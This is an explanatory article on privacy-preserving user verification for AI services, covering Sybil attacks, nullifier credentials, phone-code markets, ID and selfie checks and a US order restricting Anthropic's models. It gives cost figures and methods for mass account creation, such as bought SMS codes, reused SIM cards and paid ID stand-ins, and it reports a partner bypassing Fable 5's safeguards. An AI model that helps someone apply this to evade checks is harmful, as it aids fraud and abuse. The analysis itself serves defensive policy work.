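# Privacy-preserving ways to verify users of powerful AI services

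## What a user check has to do, and for whom

A user check is a test that a person must pass to open an account with an online service or to keep using one. It may require as little as a working email address or as much as a passport and a live selfie. Providers, the companies that run powerful AI models, depend on these checks because two of their basic controls apply to accounts. A quota limits how much an account can use, counted in model tokens, the pieces of text that providers bill for. A ban closes the account of someone who broke the rules. Neither control does much to restrict a person who can open another account a minute later for almost no money.

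A provider can try to keep abusers out by asking every new user for more information, such as a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. It has to ask everyone because it cannot tell in advance which newcomers are abusers. Honest people may well lose more from this than professional abusers, who can hand over somebody else's details. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on checks that let a provider confirm that a user is entitled to an account without learning who the user is. How much such checks could do for AI services depends first on the kind of abuse they are meant to prevent.

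### Four kinds of misuse

User checks work best against bulk use through many accounts. Someone who wants far more output than one account allows, perhaps to flood a platform with generated posts or to resell access, may run thousands of accounts that each stay within the limit. That person has to pass the check thousands of times, so even a small burden per check adds up.

Draining free quotas works the same way, with less at stake per account. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder* (2026), Claire Vo, who runs an AI tool for product managers, recounts losing tens of thousands of dollars in a year to people who farmed her free trials and resold her promotional codes. She ended free trials for good, so honest newcomers lost them too.

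Most figures on the scale of this abuse come from Stripe, a payments company that also sells a fraud filter, so they call for some caution. In a conversation that Every transcribed, Stripe put multi-account abusers at about 7% of sign-ups at the AI companies it serves. Attempted sign-ups by any "bad actor", a wider category, came to one in six, according to Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout*. Stripe's growth figures are hard to reconcile. Its employees Lin and Wang reported in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that their models detected 6.2 times more abusive trials between November 2025 and February 2026, while Fortune (2026) quoted "more than doubled" over six months. Detections also rise when the detector improves or more companies install it, so it is easier to believe that abuse grew than to believe either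 figure. Fortune also reported a more telling case, in which a Stripe client blocked fraudulent accounts and its rate of conversion to paying customers rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3. If the filter turned away no paying customers, then 22 of every 25 earlier trials were fake.

Stopping banned users from returning is a different problem, because it involves very few accounts. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a person who, in February 2026, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company already had a system for spotting banned users who come back. In a letter to the Canadian government, its vice-president for global policy said that OpenAI found the killer's second account only after the name became public (O'Leary, 2026). She did not explain how the account had got past the system, and paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT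 account* (2026) says only that the shooter "somehow" evaded it. A limit that makes it expensive to open ten thousand accounts does not stop a banned person from opening a second one, so the provider needs to recognise something that the person cannot easily change.

User checks do little to stop a single harmful request, because it takes only one account and one question, and every check lets an honest-looking person have an account. For example, OpenAI banned users with apparent links to Chinese government entities, one of whom had asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. (The model returned only public information.) A check might still deter somebody who fears being traced, but the same fear keeps honest anonymous users away. Otherwise, providers have to rely on the model's refusals and their own monitoring.

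### Who wants to stay anonymous, and why

People with sensitive health or legal questions mostly fear exposure. Someone who wants to know whether a symptom points to HIV, or whether what they did last week was a crime, may not mind having an account but would mind having their name attached to the question. The fear has some basis. O'Leary described how an automated system flags an account, human reviewers read it, and the company may refer it to the police. OpenAI had also loosened its criteria, so that a referral no longer depends on the user having discussed the target, means and timing of planned violence. That change is easy to defend after Tumbler Ridge, but a frightened person with a legal question cannot tell what would lead to a referral.

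Journalists and dissidents may need protection from a state. A provider's promise not to look at names gives them little protection, because a court order, a leak or a corrupt employee can still expose those names. They need a check in which nobody holds a record linking their name to their account.

A document or phone check shuts out people who have no valid papers or no phone of their own, such as a refugee whose passport has expired or a woman who shares a handset with her family. People who pass every check can also lose access. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026), collected complaints from ChatGPT users in November 2026, including one from a subscriber to the $200-a-month plan. OpenAI had closed that subscriber's account over an alleged link to another closed account. The user denied ever having had another, appealed, and was refused in about an hour.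 The only evidence for this is the user's word, but any system that looks for returning offenders will make some mistakes of this kind, and a stricter one will make more.

Profiling affects everyone, including people with few secrets. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) describes numbers such as the American Social Security number and India's Aadhaar as "universal join keys" because many institutions store the same number for the same person, so anyone who obtains two of their databases can merge them. A phone number given to every service works in much the same way. The firms that run identity checks can also gather data from many services. According to measurements cited in *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), in the American states that mandate age checks, one company serves over 60% of the sites that verify their visitors, and it often collects a face photo,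 an identity document and the name of the site.

### Why somebody has to vouch

In three of the four kinds of misuse (all but the single request), one actor poses as several users, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, introduced the term and proved that a provider cannot tell its users apart unless someone vouches for them.

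Douceur considers strangers who can communicate only through messages. Two of them can directly prove they are distinct only by doing something one could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at the same time. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as ρ participants. For example, a puzzle easy enough for a cheap phone lets someone with a thousand times the phone's computing power open a thousand accounts. Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test simultaneously. Otherwise, the attacker can solve puzzles one after another and create accounts without limit. AI services always face this problem because people sign up at all hours.

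Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not help much. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, any group that controls q accounts can admit as many false ones as it likes. Even a single attacker with minimal resources can exploit members who do not coordinate when they test newcomers, by presenting a different identity to each group of q members. With 10,000 honest members and q set at five, the attacker can gain 2,000 identities this way.

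Douceur concludes that only a logically central authority can reliably tie one identity to one participant. That authority may be implicit, as when a system counts internet addresses as users and so depends on the body that allocates them. Douceur warns that a seemingly unrelated change to a mechanism like this can undermine everything that relies on it. An authority also has to ensure that each person gets only one certificate. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur gives no method for this; in practice somebody has to do it by hand or in person, and then find and revoke lost and stolen certificates.

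The argument has one gap that matters for AI services. An attacker can solve puzzles endlessly because they can reuse the same computer for each one. Although a fee doesn't cap the number of accounts either, the attacker has to spend new money on each one.

### Splitting up the authority

The organization that vouches for a user can be separate from the company that reads her questions. An attester confirms that the user passed some check, such as a bank confirming that she is a customer. An issuer then gives her a token or credential based on that confirmation. A verifier, here usually the AI provider, accepts or refuses what she presents. An access token works once, while an anonymous credential is a signed statement that she can use repeatedly without anyone linking the uses. If one company plays more than one of these roles, the design has to prevent it from combining the records it holds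 in each.

Most of these designs rest on a few cryptographic tools, and it is worth being exact about what each one guarantees.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a message and that nobody has altered the message since. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. A signed file is as easy to copy as any other, so the signature does not show that the person presenting the message is the one who first received it.

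A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be "I hold a credential that this issuer signed, and it has not expired". The verifier never sees the credential, so it cannot recognise the same credential next time.

That raises an awkward question, since a provider that cannot recognise a credential cannot count its uses either. The nullifier solves this. The credential contains a secret K, and the user's software computes

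n = F(K, provider, epoch)

where F is a function whose output looks random and the epoch is the period for which a quota or pseudonym is valid, perhaps a month. The software sends n along with a zero-knowledge proof that it computed n correctly from the K in a signed credential. If the user tries to open a second account with that provider in the same month, the same n comes out and the provider refuses. At another provider, or a month later, n is a different and apparently unrelated number.

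None of these tools shows that the person at the keyboard is the person whom the attester checked.

### Five properties

Uniqueness means that one person can get only a fixed number of accounts, ideally one. Porcelli states this as a bound, under which a person can appear on a site as at most k distinct visitors within one epoch. When a verifier accepts several issuers, their allowances add up, so accepting three issuers that each give one credential per person raises the limit to three. If any one of the issuers fails to count properly, there is no limit.

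Unlinkability means that nobody can trace two uses of a token or credential to the same person. Palakodety separates the cases where two services compare records, one service compares two visits, and an issuer tracks where its credentials are used. A design can prevent linking in one case but not in another. Cryptography protects only what passes through the protocol, so a user's network address can still identify her, as can the timing if she collects a token seconds before using it.

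Banning someone means keeping them out after closing their account, which is hard to combine with unlinkability. With the nullifier above, a ban lapses at the end of the month, when n changes and the provider can no longer recognize the banned user. A longer epoch makes bans last longer but also lets the provider link more of an honest user's activity. Some anonymous credentials avoid this trade-off by having each user prove that they are not on the ban list, but this requires more computation as the list grows.

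Resistance to lending or sale is the property that cryptography supports least. Idena, a blockchain project, had people all take tests at the same moment to prove that they were human, as Douceur's argument requires. Porcelli recounts that people then rented out their keys. Porcelli's own design has the same weakness, since it cannot distinguish a rented token from one that a person lends to their own software. Uniqueness does limit the supply, because a person with one credential has only one to sell. Whether that is enough depends on how many people are willing to sell, and networks of fraudulent accounts suggest that a market exists.

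Coverage is the share of a provider's intended users who can pass the check, and it varies by place. The European Union requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet. A check built on that wallet could eventually reach most Europeans but almost nobody in Lagos.

### A yardstick: the 10,000-account campaign

To compare checks as different as a phone code and an iris scan, it helps to put the same imaginary abuser in front of each. Take a campaign that needs 10,000 working accounts and replaces each one after a ban. Its entry cost is

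C = N × p × (1 + r)

where N is the number of accounts, p is the price of passing the check once, and r is the number of replacements that each account can be expected to need.

Suppose a pass costs $0.50 (an invented price), the campaign runs for 40 days, and the provider catches each account after ten days on average. Each of the 10,000 places then needs four accounts, the original and three replacements, so the campaign pays 10,000 × $0.50 × 4 = $20,000.

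Whether $20,000 deters anyone depends on what the accounts are worth. If each earns its operator $1 before the ban, the 40,000 accounts bring in $40,000 and the campaign makes a handsome profit. At $2 a pass it would cost $80,000 and lose money. The size of the campaign drops out of this comparison. An operator who is in it for profit will carry on for as long as one pass costs less than one account earns in its lifetime. (An operator with a political aim and a fixed budget looks at the total instead, and for a government $20,000 is small change.)

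The provider can also keep the price of an account the same and catch the operator's accounts sooner. If they last five days instead of ten, the campaign needs 80,000 accounts, which cost $40,000, and each earns only about $0.50, so the operator just breaks even. Honest users don't have to hand over anything more, but the provider will close some of their accounts by mistake.

The formula is much less reassuring for the other kinds of misuse. A banned person who wants to return, or someone with no account and a single harmful request, needs to buy only one pass, for fifty cents. Any price high enough to stop either of them would probably be more than ordinary users would accept. A check that recognises the person can at least force the banned one to obtain someone else's pass, so p must be the lowest price of getting through by any route, including buying an account that has already passed.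 Honest users also pay for one pass, but the money may be the smallest part of the burden on them.

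## Phone verification

The provider texts a short code to the phone number a new user has entered, and the user types it back. This shows only that someone who could read messages to that number was signing up at that moment, not that the number belongs to them, that they will still have it tomorrow, or that they don't have fifty others. Researchers know more about the price of these codes than about the price of most other checks, because sellers post their prices openly.

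Providers nevertheless treat phone numbers as scarce and linked to individual people. In Douceur's terms, they rely on mobile operators as an implicit authority, but the operators never agreed to sell each customer only one number. Google's *Verify your account* advises people whose number has already verified too many accounts to use a friend's or relative's instead, which makes sense only if the number is not supposed to identify anyone.

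### How providers tighten the check

The simplest step is to refuse numbers that work over the internet rather than through a SIM card, the chip that connects a phone to a mobile network. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rules out internet-based numbers and landlines in *Verify your phone number*. OpenAI does the same, and explains in *What does phone verification look like?* that it associates such numbers with fraud and abuse. In the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, Anton Dek, who studies the market for verification codes, explained that platforms can spot virtual numbers because they often carry data that points to a business supplier, whereas a number on an ordinary carrier's SIM card looks like any customer's. When his team tried to verify American Facebook accounts with bought numbers, 21% of attempts succeeded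 with one big vendor and over 90% with another. The team found that much of the gap was due to whether the SIM cards were virtual or physical. Refusing virtual numbers therefore stops many attempts, but not those of buyers who choose the more successful vendor.

Some disposable phone numbers are free to use because websites publicly display the texts those numbers receive. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that people mostly use them to bypass phone verification. The number of messages involved in creating fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions, and Google and Facebook were among the companies still sending codes to these numbers.

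Providers can also limit how many accounts one phone number can verify. Anthropic allows three, although an earlier version of its page allowed only one. OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* also sets the limit at three. Google does not publish its limit, but it restricts some carriers that abusers often use, according to its *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*.

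A third option is to ask for a code again when something looks suspicious. Google sometimes demands a code at sign-in as well as at sign-up. Someone who rented a number for a single text probably cannot receive a second one, so repeat checks could hurt bulk buyers more than the first check did. This works only if the provider insists on the original number, because otherwise the abuser can buy another code.

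Phone checks do little to keep out someone who has already been banned. According to OpenAI's *Phone only signups*, the company normally removes a number from its system 30 days after a user deletes their account, but not if it had disabled the account for a violation. A banned user therefore needs a different number, which usually costs no more than a few dollars.

### What a code costs

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of text-message verifications for 197 countries and over 500 platforms. The vendors of these verifications keep banks of SIM cards and virtual numbers, receive the text for a customer and pass on the code. The researchers found seventeen vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and use four at any one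 time for the price index. A script collects the price and stock for each combination of country and platform, and the index weights its averages by stock (COTSI, *Methodology*).

These are asking prices, so they do not show how many codes people buy or how many of the accounts made with them survive. The team tested the market by creating some accounts. Jon Roozenbeek, one of its leaders, told The Jerusalem Post that with at least one service "we succeeded every time we tried."

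A code typically costs less than 30 US cents. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan.

Prices also differ between platforms, averaging $1.02 worldwide for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, but about $0.10 for X and Instagram. The researchers point out that the two messaging apps display the phone number tied to an account, so people can see which country it comes from. Anyone trying to influence Brazilians on WhatsApp needs Brazilian numbers, whereas a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing its origin.

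They checked this against 61 national elections. In the 30 days before a vote, prices in that country rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the team found no such link for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. That fits their explanation, although a 15% rise on a one-dollar code is only 15 cents. Roozenbeek also suggested that messaging apps may vet newcomers more strictly, which could explain why their prices are higher all year but not why they rise just before elections.

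As on Facebook, other people never see the phone number behind an AI chat account, so an abuser can use a number from whichever accepted country is cheapest. The index covers OpenAI, but neither its methodology page nor the university's summary gives a price for OpenAI or any other AI company. The nearest published figure is for a Google account, which also gives access to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. In December 2025, a verification code for a Google account cost $0.05 with a Malaysian number, according to Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025).

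### Do SIM rules set the price?

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and strict rules on who may buy them. The two causes can't be separated in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must also prove residency. In Türkiye, SIM cards are cheap, but registration is complex and links each number to a passport. The researchers count Türkiye among the countries where codes cost more, which suggests that registration can raise prices by itself.

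Malaysia fits this pattern less well. Buyers of prepaid SIM cards there must prove their identity, and since 2017 nobody may hold more than five. Yet on 23 December 2025 Malaysiakini found an average price of $0.40 per Malaysian verification, with over 1.7 million on offer. Registration may have made Malaysian verifications more expensive than British or American ones, but they still cost about a twelfth of the Japanese average.

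One reason may be that a vendor can sell many codes from each card. A card can generally verify only one account per platform, but Dek notes that it can serve hundreds of platforms. Suppose, for illustration, that a card costs $10 and yields 100 sales. The card then adds only ten cents to the price of each code. At that rate, five legally registered cards could yield 500 codes, so a limit per person achieves little unless somebody also checks what happens to the cards afterwards. Malaysia has planned a tighter limit of two prepaid cards per operator, but Malaysiakini notes that the country has twelve operators, so a citizen could still hold 24 cards.

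SIM costs also cannot explain why prices vary so much between platforms within one country. A code sent to a Malaysian number cost $0.01 for Discord and $1.42 for WhatsApp. Demand for accounts and each platform's vetting must explain much of that difference, so a provider has some influence over the price of getting past its check.

Laws aimed at the trade in verifications may work better than registration requirements. Vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications by September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, but vendors operating from Russia kept selling codes for other countries. A ban in one country therefore does little to help a provider that accepts numbers from many countries.

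### The cost of 10,000 accounts

The imaginary campaign from earlier needed 10,000 working accounts for 40 days and replaced each one three times, so it had to pass the check 40,000 times. The codes would cost $4,000 at the average British price, $10,400 at the American price and $197,200 at the Japanese price, but the operator can avoid the Japanese price if the provider also accepts British numbers. If each account earns $1 before its ban, as in the earlier example, British or American codes cost far too little to make the campaign unprofitable.

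A code is only part of the cost of an account. Some codes fail, and if the buyer pays for the failures, a 90% success rate raises the American price from 26 cents to 29. The operator may also need email addresses, internet connections and devices that do not reveal the scheme. The security firm HUMAN estimated that an off-the-shelf phone farm, a rack of phones that one operator controls, costs $2,790 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*. That is about $3,700 over 40 days, nearly as much as the British codes.

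An operator can also save money by buying SIM cards and using each one several times. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, worked out when this pays. If a card costs K, verifies m accounts, and each account has other costs c, the cost per account falls from K + c to

K/m + c

once the operator fills every card. Using prices from a study of Google accounts in 2013–2014, they found that a defender who assumes one number per account overestimates an abuser's costs by a factor of between 1.6 and 4.3. The old study put SIM cards at $0.14 to $0.42 each, and email addresses and solved CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots) together at about half a cent per account. Maleki and colleagues could not find a matching set of current prices, so the result shows how the mechanism works better than it shows what an account costs today.

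Anthropic moved from allowing one account per phone number to allowing three. By the formula, a $0.42 SIM card then works out to $0.14 per account, well below the price of an American code but still above that of a British one. An operator who can buy British codes therefore gains nothing from the looser limit. If SIM cards cost $0.14, the cost per account falls below five cents, about half the British price. Whether the looser limit helps abusers much therefore depends on what they now pay for SIM cards in bulk.

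Maleki and colleagues also compared strict limits with higher prices and concluded that neither is always better. With a limit, an honest person with one account pays no more, but people who need several accounts can be burdened. In their model, honest users can bear all of a one-cent increase in the price of a code while the abuser keeps using shared SIM cards. But honest users in the model buy codes on the same market as the abuser, whereas most real newcomers already have a phone. A higher code price costs these newcomers nothing, while a strict limit may shut out a relative who shares the phone.

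### What honest users give up

Where the law requires people to register SIM cards, a phone number is linked to a legal name. The AI provider may never learn that name, but it holds the number, and the mobile operator holds both, so a government that can obtain both sets of records can link the AI account to the name. The verification code usually arrives as an ordinary text message, which the operator can read, so the operator can also learn that a customer is signing up for an AI service. Anthropic promises to use the number only for verification, which should prevent marketing but does not protect a dissident from a court order.

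Buying a SIM card before identity rules tighten may not help for long. In September 2026 the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) warned refugees in Türkiye that they would have to verify their identity to keep their SIM cards working (*Important Update on Requirement for Continued Function of SIM Cards*, 2026). A refugee whose papers fail that check could lose her phone number and, with it, access to other accounts that rely on it.

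Phone numbers also link an honest person's accounts across services, as Palakodety's "universal join keys" do. Abusers largely escape this. They can rent a new number for every account, while an honest user may give the same one to her bank, her doctor and a chatbot for ten years. (An issuer could use the number as the basis for an anonymous credential, so that the AI provider would never see it.)

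Some people rent numbers to protect their privacy. One vendor told The Jerusalem Post that its customers included "ordinary individuals concerned about protecting their personal data". Roozenbeek thinks the companies do not exist for that purpose, and the scale of the market suggests he is right about most of their business, which may well include sales to resellers of AI access. But an AI provider that gets better at refusing rented numbers will also refuse the people who rent them for privacy.

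Phone verification is hardest on people who share a phone or have none. Anthropic does not let users skip the check or change their number afterwards. Three family members can open Claude accounts with one phone, but a fourth cannot, and whoever is holding the phone sees the codes. Operators also reassign old numbers, and OpenAI acknowledges that a previous owner may have already used up a number's limit. It advises people in this situation to contact support or wait for a system update.

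### Which AI services ask for a number

Claude has the strictest phone rule of the large AI services, since Anthropic requires a number from every new user. OpenAI no longer generally requires one for ChatGPT. It may ask for one when somebody opens its coding tool, Codex, in the desktop app, and it always asks before issuing a customer's first API key, which lets software use its models automatically. A check at that point is sensible because bulk abusers want automated access. Google sometimes requires a number for the account that unlocks Gemini's full features, and Moonshot AI may require one to register for its chatbot, Kimi, according to the *Kimi Privacy Policy*.

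Several services also let people chat without an account. ChatGPT allows this in supported countries, although OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* warns that some visitors may have to log in, depending on their location or network. Willison's *Start using ChatGPT instantly* noted that when OpenAI introduced this option in 2024, it blocked a wider range of prompts for people who had not logged in. Gemini generally lets signed-out visitors chat by text, but image generation, file uploads and the choice of model require an account, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. TechTactician's *6 Best AI Chat Tools You Can Use Without Signing Up (2026)* found that Baidu's chatbot and Duck.ai, which passes questions to other companies' models without the user's network address, also worked without an account in September.

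For somebody with a single embarrassing question, this may be better than any phone check, however well the provider guards the number. It is much less useful to a journalist who needs a strong model for weeks of work, and providers can withdraw the option. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Forcing Copilot Users To Login But Not For Copilot Search Answers* (2026) reported in August that Microsoft had begun requiring everyone who uses its Copilot chatbot to log in.

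Some providers collect more than a phone number. SiliconFlow, a Chinese platform that gives developers access to AI models, asks for a mobile number at login and collects a user's legal name and identity document number in its real-name check, according to its *Privacy policy summary*.

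## Government ID and selfie checks

A name and an identity number prove little on their own, because anyone who has seen another person's card can type them in. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore ask some users to photograph their identity document and often their face. Any private method would have to replace this check, which is far harder to evade than a phone code but also far more burdensome for honest users.

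### How the check works

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, a firm that verifies identities for other businesses. Users who are asked to verify their identity photograph a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic accepts only the original document, not scans, screenshots or photos of photos, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. OpenAI's rules for developers, set out in *API Organization Verification*, are nearly the same. These rules make a stolen image harder to use, because the thief has to pass it off as a physical document.

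Persona may then ask for a live selfie. Its software looks for signs that no real person is in front of the camera, such as a mask, a printed photo or a program (a "virtual camera") that feeds the website a prepared video instead of live footage. It also compares the selfie with the photo on the document. Anthropic's privacy policy allows for a template of the user's facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

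Providers learn different amounts from these checks. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age after an age check, and OpenAI never receives the images. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems either, but it can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Only contracts and internal rules separate Persona, the attester, from Anthropic, so no cryptography stops Anthropic from connecting a face with a chat history.

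Persona deletes the document and selfie within seven days of an OpenAI age check. Anthropic sets its own retention limits but does not state them on its help page. In June 2026, Anthropic told users that the data stayed between the user, Persona and Anthropic. By August it had replaced Persona's name with "our fraud prevention partners", which could include other firms.

Even when Persona deletes the images, it or OpenAI may have to keep a record that lets them recognise the person later. OpenAI lets each developer verify only one account or organisation, and it cannot enforce that limit unless one of the two companies can tell that someone has already verified. A provider that wants to keep out banned users needs the same kind of record for as long as the ban lasts.

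### Who has to show a document

OpenAI began with developers, introducing a check called Verified Organization in April 2025. The check unlocked its advanced models for customers who use them through their own software. One ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI no longer mentions the 90 days and warns that people who attempt several verifications may lose access. Developers who fail the check keep the access they already had, so a mistake does less harm. However, OpenAI does not let its staff override a result and gives no details about individual decisions.

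Ordinary ChatGPT users who show a document do so mainly to prove their age. OpenAI introduced age prediction on 20 January 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of their account. If it mistakes an adult for a minor, they get a restricted version of ChatGPT until they verify their age with a selfie, a document or both, depending on the country. Users who verify are no longer subject to age prediction, so an adult can stop OpenAI from analyzing their habits to estimate their age by letting Persona see their face or passport.

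Some countries require age checks by law, as OpenAI notes in *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*. These checks do little against bulk abuse, because proof that someone is an adult does not show how many accounts they have. (Some anonymous credentials can prove age without a name.)

OpenAI also occasionally asks users for a government ID for compliance and security, and makes no exceptions, according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. In June 2026, Wallstreetcn reported that ChatGPT had begun asking ordinary users for a document and a video selfie in which they turned their head and blinked. The report relied mainly on one developer's screenshot, so it is unclear how many people received the request.

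Anthropic began its checks in April 2026. According to TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026), it introduced them gradually, asking people to verify when they tried certain advanced features or during routine account checks. On 10 June, Anthropic emailed many users about a new privacy policy, effective 8 July, that covered identity and age verification. Michael Aciman, a spokesperson, said the change affected only a small subset of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal.

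That is narrower than Anthropic's help page, which still lists access to "certain capabilities" and routine integrity checks among the possible occasions for verification. By August, Anthropic was also verifying organisations, which have to supply a legal name, an address, a registration number and a photo ID from the person acting for them.

One purpose of the checks is to enforce limits on where people may use Claude. Anthropic does not offer it in China, but Osawa reported in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Chinese businesses, including large technology firms, had been getting around the restriction. A co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to the programming tool Claude Code soon after Anthropic announced the checks, though he could not be sure they were the reason.

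### Verified access to riskier capabilities

Providers' case for identity checks is strongest when the danger of a request depends on who is making it. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in software may want to fix them or exploit them. A provider that knows nothing about its users has to help both defenders and attackers or refuse both, and refusing leaves defenders without a tool that attackers may find elsewhere.

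OpenAI made this argument in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026). The programme lets security workers verify their identity and then get fewer refusals. According to Willison (2026), they submit a photo of a government ID, which Persona processes. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also added higher tiers, whose members could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work.

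OpenAI presents identity checks as an objective alternative to deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves". This argument has some force when OpenAI's system is compared with Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic was then offering Mythos Preview, its model with strong hacking abilities, to only about 40 organisations. An independent researcher with a passport and no contacts at an AI company would probably prefer OpenAI's system, because the check would give her access she would not otherwise have.

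A passport does not show what its holder intends to do, and OpenAI does not treat it as enough for the top tier. Willison pointed out that people who wanted the best security tools still had to fill in a separate application form, so OpenAI's approach was closer to Anthropic's than it sounded. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI reviews each request instead of approving it automatically, and considers the applicant's intended use as well as their identity. Both levels also involve monitoring, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

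The identity check therefore serves mostly to make users accountable. A person who knows that the provider could identify her to the police has more to lose by misusing the model. To hold her accountable, the provider also has to see what she does. OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict its more permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain. To use such models, a security researcher may have to give up both her anonymity and the confidentiality of her work.

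Verification can also give users earlier access. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A delay of a few days matters little to most people, but a longer one would put anonymous users at a disadvantage.

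### The order that required a nationality check

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

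The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it could comply only by shutting out everyone, including Americans. ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability* points out that an order about location would have been easier to follow, because a service can block places without knowing who its users are, whereas it has to identify each user to sort them by citizenship.

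Anthropic had been running identity checks for two months by then, but only on some users. Even checking everyone might not have answered the government's question, because Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually do not show nationality. Passports would not have settled every case either. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the order probably rested on export-control law, and notes that a control on the model itself would not apply to foreign employees with permanent residence in the United States. If the order made the same exception, a passport check would have put these employees in the wrong group. A credential that proves the relevant status without revealing a name might work better, provided that users already held one when the order arrived.

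The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein thought the order's legal basis was plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. He called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

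The restrictions on Fable 5 ended because Anthropic changed the model's safeguards. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Users around the world regained access on 1 July.

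Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about failed safeguards and more joint research. It did not mention a nationality check. Unless it has since learned the citizenship of most of its users, a similar order would probably lead to another general shutdown.

### What a verified account costs

Sellers now advertise accounts that have already passed the check. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found Claude accounts registered to residents of Indonesia on sale for 350 to 2,400 yuan, depending on the subscription plan. The sellers did not guarantee that Anthropic would leave the accounts open. Since the price varies by plan, it may include the subscription, so the verification itself may cost less.

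Some people also reportedly take the check for someone else. A post on the Chinese social network RedNote described a man who rode a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra and offered villagers cash to verify accounts he would then sell. The Indonesian outlet Tirto.id covered the post, but Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed that any of these deals were completed.

A similar story comes from Russia, where Claude is not officially available. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reported that intermediaries charged 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get a customer's account through the check. The intermediaries paid citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, some of them found on building sites, a small sum to show their documents. It added that customers could still lose their accounts afterwards. Life.ru receives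 Russian state funding and took the story from Baza, a Telegram channel, so this report is also unconfirmed.

These stories are at least plausible, because a paid stand-in can pass the check with their own ID and face. Persona can confirm that the two match, but not that the same person will use the account later.

Persona reports mostly cruder attempts. Persona (2026) examined over 27 million selfies from early 2026 that its software had rejected for reasons related to fraud. In 86.2% of these cases, somebody had held a picture, mask or screen up to the camera, or done something equally simple. Only about a quarter involved AI-generated content. Even attackers who replaced the camera's video with their own used footage of real people about three times as often as AI-generated faces (2.8 million attempts against 0.95 million).

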